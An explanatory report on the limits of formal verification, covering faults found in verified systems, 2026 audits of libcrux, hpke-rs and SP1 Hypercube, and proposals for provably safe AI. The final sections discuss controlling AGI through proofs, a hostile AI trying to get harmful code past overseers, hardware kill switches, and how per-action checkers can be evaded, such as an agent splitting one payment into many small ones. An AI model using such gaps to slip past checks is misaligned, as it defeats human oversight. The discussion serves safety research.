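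The trials are impressive because the attackers started from a position that most real intruders would have to work to reach. But the trials tested a whole design, and the proofs were only one part of it. The developers write that most of the software on the vehicles had no proof of correctness, and that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole vehicle was informal. DARPA states that its researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods". That phrase can include techniques weaker than proof, such as writing code in Ivory, a language that prevents certain crashes but does not ensure that a program does the right thing. Dividing the software into partitions might have stopped many attacks even on an unverified kernel, but nobody tested this. Most of the accounts of success come from the agency that paid for the work or the people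 who did it.

The 2017 flight took place almost a year before Spectre became public, so it provides little evidence about attacks of that kind. Such attacks would also have been a poor way to crash the helicopter because they reveal secrets and do not directly change data, though an attacker could have used a stolen cryptographic key to send false commands.

### The faults by point of failure

| Point of failure | Case | Where the fault lay | Effect |
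|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | IronFleet (1 fault, disputed) | No requirement that each request take effect exactly once | None in the existing program |
| Wrong specification | Chapar (1) | A check that could never fail | A client's guarantee went unchecked |
| Model does not match the artifact | CompCert (2) | No limit on a number inside an instruction | The assembler rejected the output |
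| Model does not match the artifact | Verdi (1) | No limit on stack memory | Servers could crash |
| Model does not match the artifact | seL4 | Timing channels and processor flaws | Secrets could leak |
| Proof covers less than the claim | CompCert (6) | Unproved front end | Silent mistranslation |
| Proof covers less than the claim | Verdi and Chapar (10) | Interface code and a library it used | Crashes, lost data, wrong answers |
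| Proof covers less than the claim | WPA2 | Key installation, absent from both proofs | Attackers could read Wi-Fi traffic |
| Checker accepts a bad proof | IronFleet (3) | Software around the prover | False reports of success |

The pattern favours proof, but partly by definition, since a sound proof about an accurate model rules out faults in the proved part. The faults found in comparable unproved code are more informative. Csmith exposed errors in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a bug can survive in a proved component only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

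Those 12 bugs were about 2 per cent of the 555 in the sample. Storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. Proving the protocol correct therefore removes bugs that may be serious but are rare, and leaves unverified the parts where most bugs occur. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users.

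Verifiers also tend to choose components that are small, stable and easy to specify, and these might have had fewer faults than other components even without a proof. The evidence comes from one compiler, three research prototypes and a few famous cases, all open enough for outsiders to examine. Few people used the prototypes, so faults that appear only after long or unusual use may have gone unnoticed.

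Investigators also find some kinds of fault more easily than others. A crash is obvious, and Csmith can detect a wrong translation when compilers disagree. A missing requirement causes no visible failure until somebody needs it, and the researchers found IronFleet's only because they expected a guarantee that its developers had never intended to prove. The table's count of two specification faults is therefore probably too low.

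## What did outside audits of verified code find in 2026?

In 2026 outsiders examined software whose makers had announced machine-checked proofs and found faults in the specifications and theorems as well as in the unproved code. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer at the consultancy Symbolic Software, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs, four of them in specifications and proofs. Cody Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found complete and correct theorems for only 51 of the 62 processor instructions that the makers of SP1 Hypercube had announced as verified. Neither reported a fault in the logical core of a proof checker. The faults in the specifications and proofs arose because people had stated the wrong theorem, left a proof unfinished or told the checker to skip it.

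### One company under two names

libcrux is a library of cryptographic algorithms written in Rust. According to Cryspen's *About us*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Franziskus Kiefer and Jonathan Protzenko founded Cryspen, its maker, in December 2021 to bring verification tools from research laboratories into commercial software. A documentation page, Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3*, has the heading "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". A few lines below comes a warning that the library is a pre-release and that anyone who wants to use it in production should first contact the maintainers. Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal had already adopted some of the company's code by October 2025, according to the programme of the OpenSSL Conference (2025). This was post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

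The company appears in the dispute as both Cryspen and CE Labs. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), dated 25 June, said that Kiefer would lead a cryptographic engineering spin-off called CE Labs, while Bhargavan would lead Cryspen and concentrate on verification tools. Kobeissi's firm then put the new name into its old posts, so one post of 7 March exists both as Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) and as Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (2026), with nearly the same text. The work that Kobeissi criticised dates from before the split.

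### A counter that returned to zero

HPKE is a standard way to encrypt messages to anyone who has published a public key, and hpke-rs is Cryspen's implementation. Signal's software and OpenMLS, a library for group messaging, depend on hpke-rs. A sender and receiver can set up a shared context once and use it for many messages. For each message, hpke-rs uses a counter to calculate a different encryption nonce, a number that must never be reused with the same key.

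In Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, Kobeissi described a fault in this counter. It was a 32-bit number, so after 4,294,967,296 messages it returned to zero and the nonces repeated. The developers had included a check for an exhausted counter, but it tested for 2^96 − 1, which no 32-bit number can reach. Rust normally stops a program on overflow in test builds, but not in the faster release builds. Repeated nonces expose messages in the same way as the repeated packet numbers in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. With AES-GCM, one of the ciphers that HPKE allows, an attacker can also recover the authentication key and forge messages.

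RustSec, the Rust community's database of vulnerabilities, gives the fault a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Its entry, *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), explains that the fault affects only applications that encrypt a very large number of messages in one context. The counter would take 136 years to return to zero at one message a second, and about 50 days at a thousand a second. The repaired version uses a 64-bit counter and detects an overflow.

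The fault did not contradict a theorem, because nobody had proved anything about this counter. Formal verification does seem designed to catch such a fault, although Kobeissi wrote that his first findings were not "the kinds of bugs that formal verification is designed to catch". He later explained in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* that Cryspen's verification tool, hax, requires a proof that each ordinary addition does not overflow. An attempt to verify the counter with hax would therefore have failed at this line. The fault is a reason to extend the proofs, as well as to tell users what they don't cover.

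Of the thirteen vulnerabilities Kobeissi reports, he counts nine in unverified code. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps changing a conversation's keys. Two of the thirteen were already known. Filippo Valsorda, another cryptographer, had reported one of these in November 2025, after libcrux generated different keys from the same starting value on two machines. On ARM processors without special instructions for the SHA-3 hash function, a substitute routine passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the result.

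### Bhargavan's reply and the record of HACL*

Bhargavan answered on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first post, in Cryspen's essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. He wrote that the company had verified many of the core modules of its post-quantum code, but not all of libcrux. The guarantees covered runtime safety (the code does not crash) and functional correctness. Users still had to trust hax, the Rust compiler and the processor-specific functions that came with the compiler. Cryspen also had not proved that the compiled program didn't leak secrets through its timing. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code. He took the blame for the ARM routine, which he had written himself, and said the machines he tested on never used it. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

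An earlier library called HACL* gave him good reason to expect this. Bhargavan's former team at the French institute Inria built it with Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. They wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, and generated 135,000 lines of lower-level code for use in products such as Firefox and Linux. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C code that connect the library to different machines.

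A small unverified part produced more bugs than a verified part about 75 times its size. The comparison is imperfect because code that deals with many kinds of machine is prone to mistakes, and the figures come from one of the library's creators. But Firefox and Linux developers had tested and reviewed the generated code for years, and mistakes in the arithmetic of an encryption algorithm tend to show up when two programs try to communicate. The verified code took a lot of work. In slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan put the effort at three researchers and four PhDs.

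libcrux inherits only part of this record. It contains HACL* code translated into Rust, but its developers wrote the post-quantum algorithms afresh in Rust and verified them with hax. Those algorithms are where Kobeissi looked next.

### Correct code and a wrong specification

Kobeissi treated Bhargavan's sentence as an invitation, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* presents three faults in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a US government standard with which two computers agree on a secret key. One concerns decompression. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits before sending them, and the receiver expands them again. To expand a number *y*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329 / 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number division, which always rounds down, a programmer gets the nearest number by first adding half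 the divisor:

standard: (3,329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*

libcrux specification: (3,329 × *y* + 1,664) / 2^*d*

The number 1,664 is correct in the opposite operation, compression, which divides by 3,329. Bhargavan, who wrote the specification in August 2024, had used it in both places. When *d* = 1, the size ML-KEM uses for the bits of the secret message, the standard expands 0 to 0 and 1 to 1,665, but the specification expands them to 832 and 2,496. A receiver reads anything from 833 to 2,496 as a 1 and everything else as a 0. The wrong formula puts both values at the edge of their ranges, and since ML-KEM deliberately adds small random errors, an error of +1 would flip the bit.

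Symbolic Software overstates the mistake slightly when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of *d* in the standard. They do when *d* is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but when *d* is 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The Rust program used the right formula, so the mistake in the specification gave no user a wrong key. Correct code cannot satisfy a wrong specification, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the error. But the build system admitted the relevant module, which means that F* accepted its statements without checking their proofs. Cryspen's public status table still marked the module as verified for correctness.

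The same version of the specification left out a step in encryption. ML-KEM represents polynomials in two forms, and without that step the specification added a polynomial in one form to polynomials in the other. Again the program was correct. The third fault was a false lemma in the proofs. It stated that each of the 12-bit numbers a function reads fits into a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the line from the one-bit case, in a change meant to replace an admitted proof with a real one. F* never checked the new lemma because the build skipped modules that were slow to check unless someone requested them, and Kobeissi found no automated process that did so.

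Kobeissi later reported a fourth fault, in the proofs for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. According to *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of his paper by the security firm Red Sky Alliance, one axiom about processor instructions defined multiplication as multiplying a number by itself instead of by a second number, so 3 times 5 would be 9. Proofs that relied on this axiom proved nothing about the operation they were meant to cover.

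Whether Bhargavan's statement was wrong depends on what "verified code" includes. All four faults are in specifications and proofs, which do not run, so they do not show that a verified function ever computed a wrong result. But he also said in his reply that every proposed change had to "reverify all the code" before the company accepted it. If Kobeissi read the build files correctly, that was untrue of the modules where he found the faults. Anyone relying on the status table would have believed that a machine had checked the ML-KEM code against the standard, but the evidence that the code was right came from tests and careful reading, as it does for ordinary libraries.

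### Five types of failure and Amazon's library

Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types, according to where the verification boundary failed. In Red Sky Alliance's summary they are:

1. Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model that the proofs use.
2. Code that calls proved functions leaves out a required check or mishandles an error.
3. The specification is consistent but lacks a requirement that real users have.
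4. Code that assembles proved parts into a complete function contains a mistake, such as a wrong variable.
5. The specification or the proof is itself wrong, often because the build never ran the check.

The third type includes a fault in libcrux's ECDSA signatures. Anyone who has a valid signature (*r*, *s*) can, without knowing the secret key, produce a second one, (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a fixed number. The basic algorithm allows this, but Bitcoin accepts only the signature with the smaller second number, because otherwise a stranger could change a transaction's identifier.

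Most of these types match faults that earlier studies had found in CompCert and Verdi. One new type is a proof that the developers listed as complete but no machine had checked. The VIPER case was similar, since its brochure promised a proof that was still unfinished, but the gap in libcrux was in public build files where any programmer could find it.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but the developers handled them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library, reruns them automatically on every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which processors.

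Slides that Amazon Web Services (2026) presented in May on mlkem-native and mldsa-native, which implement the same two standards, show how specific such a description can be. Amazon lists 191 and 193 proofs of memory and type safety for the C code. The 36 and 27 proofs for the assembly code also cover functional correctness and timing, so a reader can see that the C code has the weaker guarantee. Precise labels do not prevent faults, and the programme of ICMC (2026), a conference on cryptographic modules, includes a talk about a case in which the verification approach chosen for mlkem-native missed a problem.

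### Programs that pass the proof and are still wrong

In April 2026 Kobeissi turned from the library to hax, a tool that translates Rust into F* in 35 steps. Nobody has proved that the translation preserves a program's meaning. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five small cryptographic programs to show what can go wrong. All five compile, pass functional tests and translate without a warning, yet each has a security gap that the proof does not reveal.

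One program prepares a secret key for Ed25519, a signature algorithm. It should set a certain bit to 0, but a deliberate mistake sets it to 1. The next line uses a hax command that makes F* assume, without proof, that the bit is 0. This contradiction lets F* prove anything about the rest of the function. Signatures from this program still pass a simple test of signing and then checking, so only a test of the key itself would detect the error.

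Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which scrambles data by rotating 32-bit words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The program is correct, but the F* library declares rotation only as an operation that takes a word and returns a word, without specifying which word it returns. A program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would also have passed the proof. Ordinary testing protects users from this weakness, because standard test data would have caught the wrong rotations immediately.

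F* fully accepted three of the five programs, including these two. It could not complete the checks on the other two for a reason unrelated to the faults, and Kobeissi argues that in practice projects accept such modules without completing the checks. The programs are demonstrations, and he did not claim to have found the same faults in libcrux. He granted that hax "verifies what it claims to verify" for simple functions whose loops run a fixed number of times, and that one of the gaps could be fixed with one line. Fixing other gaps would require translating from a later stage of the Rust compiler, where more of the program's behaviour is explicit.

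### The quarrel over advisories

The two sides agreed on most of the individual bugs and disagreed mainly about how to disclose them. Kobeissi submitted his first four repairs in public. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen closed them without adopting them, blocked his account on the code-sharing site GitHub and called the disclosures irresponsible. The company has a reasonable case, since a public repair reveals a fault to attackers before users have had time to upgrade, and Bhargavan asked researchers to report vulnerabilities by e-mail. Kobeissi answered that Cryspen had publicly thanked other people who reported bugs in the open. He also complained that the company later applied his repairs without crediting him.

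The company's own notice for libcrux, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits him as the first to report two of the faults. But users could learn little about the danger from the notices. The notice of 13 February for hpke-rs, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G433-PQ76-6CMF* (2026), lists the repeated nonces as "Fix potential overflow in context counter". A user could not have guessed from this that an attacker might read messages.

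Many Rust programmers learn about vulnerabilities from an automatic tool that searches the RustSec database, so an entry there mattered more than a line in a list of changes. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post on the pro-Kobeissi blog flyingpenguin, reports that a RustSec maintainer closed the entries Kobeissi proposed and that the Rust project later banned him from its chat forum, citing harassment. The blog also quotes Valsorda as telling the technology news site *The Register* that the nonce fault seemed valid but that the affair looked increasingly like harassment of open-source maintainers.

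In late March, about seven weeks after Kobeissi's first post, Cryspen submitted its own entries to RustSec. According to flyingpenguin, they carried the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. Bhargavan told *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories". He was conceding poor communication about the faults, which Cryspen had repaired in February. The company does not appear to have withdrawn its statement about the verified code. The ratings also differed between databases. GitLab's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), as it stood in May, rated the hpke-rs faults at 7.5 and counted only a loss of availability, whereas RustSec's rating for the repeated nonces counted a loss of secrecy and integrity.

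Both sides had something to gain. Cryspen sold high-assurance cryptography, and the same person wrote its reply and the faulty specification. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, which it advertised as faster in 43 of 62 comparisons. These interests are a reason to discount the adjectives both sides used. They matter less for the faults themselves, which anyone can check by multiplying out the decompression formula or reading the build files.

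Kobeissi's posts describe more bugs than his paper does. By 7 March he had counted sixteen, after adding five in related projects. One made a program reject about three quarters of valid signatures. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the standard encoding adds a byte to any number whose first bit is 1. The program accepted only numbers of exactly 32 bytes, so it rejected every signature in which either number started with a 1. Another bug was in Bertie, an implementation of the TLS protocol that protects web traffic. Researchers had studied Bertie with formal methods, but it never checked whether a server's certificate belonged to the site the user wanted to reach.

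### Sixty-two announced instructions

The review of SP1 Hypercube was less contentious. SP1, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, which others can check instead of rerunning the program. The programs consist of instructions for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. On 9 October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 against the official RISC-V specification. The announcement listed 62 instructions.

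Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared this list with the published Lean files. SP1 records each executed instruction as a row of numbers (34 for addition), and a set of equations determines which rows are acceptable. By the Lean theorem for addition, if a row satisfies all the equations and its starting values match the processor's state, then SP1 changes the registers exactly as the official specification requires.

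Each theorem covers a single instruction. A theorem about a whole program would also need proofs about how SP1 links its tables and tracks memory, which Succinct disclosed among its assumptions. The Lean files also contain four axioms, two of which state that a certain memory check always succeeds. Gunton considers these two true, and thinks the developers used axioms only because Lean could not work through a loop in the official specification within its limits.

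### A valid jump that SP1 rejected

The first problem appeared in testing, when SP1 version 6.0.2 failed two of the 64 official compatibility tests for its type of RISC-V processor. One failure involved an instruction that SP1 has never implemented, and the other involved JALR, an instruction that makes a program continue at a new address.

JALR finds the address by adding a constant to the number in a register and then setting the lowest bit of the sum to zero. If the register contains 4,097 and the constant is 0, the sum is 4,097, and clearing its lowest bit gives 4,096. That is a valid address because instructions in SP1 start at multiples of 4. SP1 left out the clearing step and tested 4,097, which is not a multiple of 4, so it rejected a valid program. In Gunton's tests, the software that produces the certificates crashed.

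Succinct had made the same omission in the equations, the code that fills in the rows and the code that runs the program, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Compilers almost never produce such a jump, but someone could write one deliberately to stop the system from producing certificates.

The Lean theorems did not rule this out because they concern only soundness, the property that SP1 never certifies a wrong result. A system that rejected every program would be sound. The theorems apply to rows that satisfy the equations, and no row for the jump to 4,096 does. Nobody had tried to prove completeness, the separate property that SP1 accepts every correct run. Starting with soundness made sense, since a false certificate is usually worse than a missing one, but the announcement used the word "correctness", which most readers would take to include both.

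The theorem for JALR explicitly assumed that the sum was divisible by 4 before any bit was cleared, which excludes 4,097. A developer had written in a comment next to this assumption that a newer version of SP1 would make it provable. Anyone who compared the assumption with the RISC-V manual could have found the problem without running a test.

### What an AI-assisted audit added

Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had an AI agent go through the remaining theorems, giving it the JALR fault as an example. The agent listed every theorem with its assumptions and assessed whether each theorem and its assumptions were reasonable for RISC-V. It found two kinds of error that Gunton thinks people reviewing only the lists of assumptions would have missed.

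One finding was a vacuous theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares a signed number with a constant. SP1 handles SLTI together with an unsigned comparison, and one entry in the row indicates which of the two is meant. The theorem correctly assumed that this entry was 1, the value for SLTI, but a developer had also copied an assumption from the unsigned case that it was 0. No row can meet both conditions, so Lean correctly accepted the proof, and would have accepted it whatever the equations for SLTI were. Once someone removed the extra assumption, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had been handling the instruction correctly.

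The other error was in the specifications of instructions that load data from memory. LH loads two bytes and LW loads four, but the Lean files gave both a width of one byte. If two neighbouring bytes contain 52 and 18, LH should load 52 + 18 × 256 = 4,660, while a one-byte load gives 52. The theorems therefore compared SP1 with the wrong instruction. If SP1 loads two bytes correctly, the theorem for LH is false, and presumably Lean accepted it only because its proof had gaps.

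The theorems for six of the seven loading instructions had incomplete proofs. Lean lets people write *sorry* in place of a missing argument, and the developers had left it in lemmas about extending short numbers to 64 bits. An unfinished theorem is easier to detect than a vacuous one, because Lean's command for listing axioms reveals every use of *sorry*. The files contained no theorem for three more instructions.

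| Group | Announced | Complete and correct | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI: vacuous theorem |
| Jumps, branches and address calculations | 10 | 7 | JALR: valid inputs excluded; LUI and AUIPC: no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | LB and LBU: unfinished; LH, LHU, LW and LWU: unfinished, wrong width; LD: no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

Most of the problems were in the proofs Succinct handled itself. It had hired Nethermind to prove only the theorems about arithmetic and logic instructions, and 40 of those 41 held up. Succinct's own staff took on the other 21 and completed 11. Those may have been harder to prove, since they involve memory and jumps, but the announcement presented all 62 as finished.

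JALR is the only one of the eleven instructions for which Gunton reports a fault in SP1 itself. For the other ten, the problems were errors or omissions in the proofs, and an instruction without a valid proof may still work correctly. The compatibility tests offer some reassurance about the loading instructions, but they ran on the part of SP1 that executes programs, not on the equations the theorems are about.

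Succinct promptly acknowledged the JALR fault and fixed it in version 6.1.0. Gunton praised the company for stating its assumptions, but wrote that the announcement "contained significant misleading statements", which he attributed partly to simplification for a general audience and partly to errors in the proofs. His team did not update the Lean files after the fix, and the published files do not record which version of SP1 they describe.

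## What do proposals for provably safe AI say would be proved?

Proposals for provably safe AI call for proofs about a neural network, the software and hardware around it, each action the AI takes, and the effects of those actions on the world. Proponents expect early results mainly for software and hardware, where verification already has a track record. They acknowledge the most limits on proofs about effects on the world, even though the harm they fear would occur there. The main proposals are a 2023 manifesto, a framework that 17 researchers published in 2024, and a £59 million British research programme.

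### Proofs that an AI finds and a short program checks

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim, that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Companies currently train models to behave as people prefer. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate, because anyone can alter an open model and a hostile AI could search for weaknesses its makers missed.

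Their argument relies on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard. Checking a proof is easy, and a 300-line Python program can do it for Metamath, a simple proof language. An AI can therefore do the searching even if nobody trusts it. If it tries to get a harmful program past its overseers and the program violates the specification, no valid proof exists, so a sound checker will reject every attempt. People have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof or the AI that wrote it.

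This is de Bruijn's approach with a hostile author instead of an honest one, so faults like the one that led to the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture matter more.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware to enforce the proofs. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program arrives with a proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. Their plan has three steps:

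1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. A worldwide industry standard requires hardware and operating systems to run only such code, with specifications that match the risk.

One proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Under the proposal, the design software would produce only designs with a proof of safety, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without such a proof. An attacker would have to defeat several independent safeguards.

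They argue that this is necessary as well as useful, citing Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the incompleteness theorem that limits proof assistants). The completeness theorem shows that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If there is no proof that it can never reach a dangerous state, then some sequence of steps leads to one, and a powerful AI may find that sequence. This reasoning is valid for a complete mathematical description of a computer, but, as Barwise cautioned, the physical computer may not fit the description.

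### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Proofs about programs cover what goes into a computer and what comes out. Whether a chatbot's medical advice hurts anyone also depends on the patient. For this reason Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, add the AI's surroundings to what the verifiers must describe. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components:

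- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Given a situation and an action, it returns what could happen next and how likely each result is.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a procedure that produces a guarantee, which others can audit, that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

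Each component can be stronger or weaker, and the authors rank the options on numbered scales.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
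| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition is more lenient than the word "guaranteed" suggests, since it also admits estimates that would become exact only with unlimited computing time. At level 9 the guarantee takes this form:

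in world model *M*, the probability that the system violates the specification ≤ *ε*

Ordinary formal verification is the case where *ε* is zero. *M* may also contain a range for a probability that nobody knows exactly. If the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road is given as 1 to 5 per cent, the guarantee has to hold for every value in that range.

Like any proof about a model, the guarantee is only as good as *M*. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. Suppose verifiers have proved that a system satisfies its specification for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most *δ* at each step. The real system will then satisfy the specification with a probability of at least

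(1 − *δ*)^*n*.

If *δ* is one in a million, this is 99 per cent for 10,000 steps but only about 37 per cent for a million, which take less than 12 days at one step a second. A system that runs for years would need either a far better model or a way to limit the damage when the model fails. The paper suggests letting the AI run for a fixed period before it needs a new check, and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model.

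They believe the effort is necessary because tests cannot rule out failures that nobody has found. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to argue that engineers manage without proof.

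### Proofs about a neural network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), by three formal verification researchers at Berkeley, was an early explanation of why it is hard even to state what should be proved about such a network. One example is a component of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. To prove the component correct, verifiers would need a mathematical definition of what a person looks like to a camera. The researchers thought such specifications would be hard to write, and perhaps impossible for tasks like passing as human in conversation.

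They therefore recommend writing a specification for the whole car. The rule that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down and does not refer to the network. But proving it requires a model of the traffic as well as of the car, and in a city at rush hour it may be impossible even to list everything that matters. Verifiers usually handle such uncertainty by letting the model include more behaviour than can occur, but with traffic this would produce too many false alarms, as it did for the Arduino programs. The researchers instead propose working out which assumptions about the surroundings are enough to guarantee the distance, and having the car check them as it drives. They had managed this only in simple cases.

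"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" defines verified AI as the goal of designing AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances" of correctness. It treats proof as an ideal and counts some simulation-based methods as formal verification. This is more cautious than the manifesto, though Seshia, who co-wrote the paper, later co-wrote the 2024 framework.

Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly avoid proofs about neural networks by not deploying them. They consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". In their view, networks are powerful because they learn well. A small change to a network's settings changes its output slightly, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't be guided this way. They think that once training is over, ordinary software could do the same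 work about as fast, and people could verify that software.

They suggest two ways to obtain that software. One is for the AI to write down what it has learned as code, much as physicists write equations for how objects fall. The other is for a second AI to inspect the first one's network and translate the algorithms it finds into code. This second method draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. As a test, they propose training a network to sort lists and then having a tool recover a sorting program from it. Verifiers could prove that the recovered program sorts every list, even if the network occasionally fails.

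They concede that the first method may need an AI already at the level of AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. In 2023 the second method relied on a small field whose members still did most of the work by hand. Sorting is also far simpler than what a language model does. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a readable version of an AI's decision procedure may be more complicated than a model of its surroundings, just as a program that plays chess well is more complicated than the rules of chess.

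Some proofs are possible without converting the neural network into another kind of program. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 plan for the British programme, describes certificates for neural controllers, such as a controller that helps run a power grid. The classic example of such a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system moves towards a stable state. Maurer's proof about the sorting program used the same idea. Nobody could write the function by hand for a complicated controller, but an AI can learn one and a small checker can confirm that it has the required property. The resulting proof is about the controller and the grid together, so it still needs a model of the grid.

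### Proofs about software and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to start with the many useful specifications that are much easier to write than "don't drive humanity extinct". They think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Proving that a computer meets this specification would help stop outsiders from stealing or misusing a powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagine chips that work only in approved places, or that stop working unless a regulator keeps sending them digital tokens.

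In these cases the proof is about the locking mechanism. A proof that a chip stops without tokens would apply to every program on the chip, however intelligent, so nobody would need to understand the AI to prove it. But the lock would not restrict what the AI does while the tokens keep arriving.

The 2024 framework, co-authored by Tegmark, extends the argument to the world's existing software, which contains many bugs that attackers can exploit. It proposes an AI "software engineer" that infers what old code was supposed to do, agrees on a specification with the people concerned, and writes a verified replacement. A related proposal is to have AI translate programs from C into Rust and prove that each new program is equivalent to the old one. This largely avoids the need to write a specification, because the old program serves as one. It would also preserve the old program's mistakes, so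 the proposal also requires that the new program be free of certain types of security flaw. The framework reports successful translation only in simple cases.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI in 2023 could not yet write and verify software as they wanted. They noted that people had needed "gargantuan effort" to prove seL4 correct, and expected AI to make such work fast and routine. They listed more unsolved problems for hardware than for software. Nobody had a practical framework for proofs about physical devices, and such proofs would have to limit the error in treating a device as a computation. They mentioned a chip design in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a back door. A secure device could erase its secret keys when it detects tampering, but attackers could then disable it by triggering the alarm. An adversary with enough energy can probably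 destroy any device, so the wider system has to survive the loss.

### Proofs about each action

The AI itself can also remain unverified if its proposed actions are checked. In the 2024 framework, a verifier must approve each output before it takes effect. One example is an AI for biological engineering that must show, for each DNA sequence it proposes, that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. Proving this for one sequence may be much easier than proving it for every sequence the AI could suggest.

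What such a check can prove depends on the information available to the checker. Suppose an AI agent makes payments for a company. Given only the payment request, a checker can prove that the amount is under £1,000, but not that the recipient is honest. A rule about single payments also does not prevent the agent from sending £900 ten times.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built on language models, finds that checking actions as they happen is the most mature approach and the only one with a demonstrated use in production. However, its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. The survey also finds that software translating ordinary-language instructions into formal specifications usually gets the form right but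 often gets the meaning wrong, so a checker could enforce the wrong rule on every action.

### Proofs about the future of the world

The most ambitious target for proof is an AI's effect on the world. The 2024 definition requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI and its surroundings that matters to the specification. The authors' examples differ greatly in how much this involves. For an AI that translates C into Rust, the world model has to describe which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. For an AI that designs interventions in the climate, it has to describe how the climate responds. The authors say this AI would generate solutions that "verifiably stabilise the climate system" without damaging ecosystems. The logic is the same in both cases, but programmers can define a program's permitted inputs, whereas scientists have to discover how the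 climate behaves. McCarthy drew the same contrast with the two specifications for an airport program.

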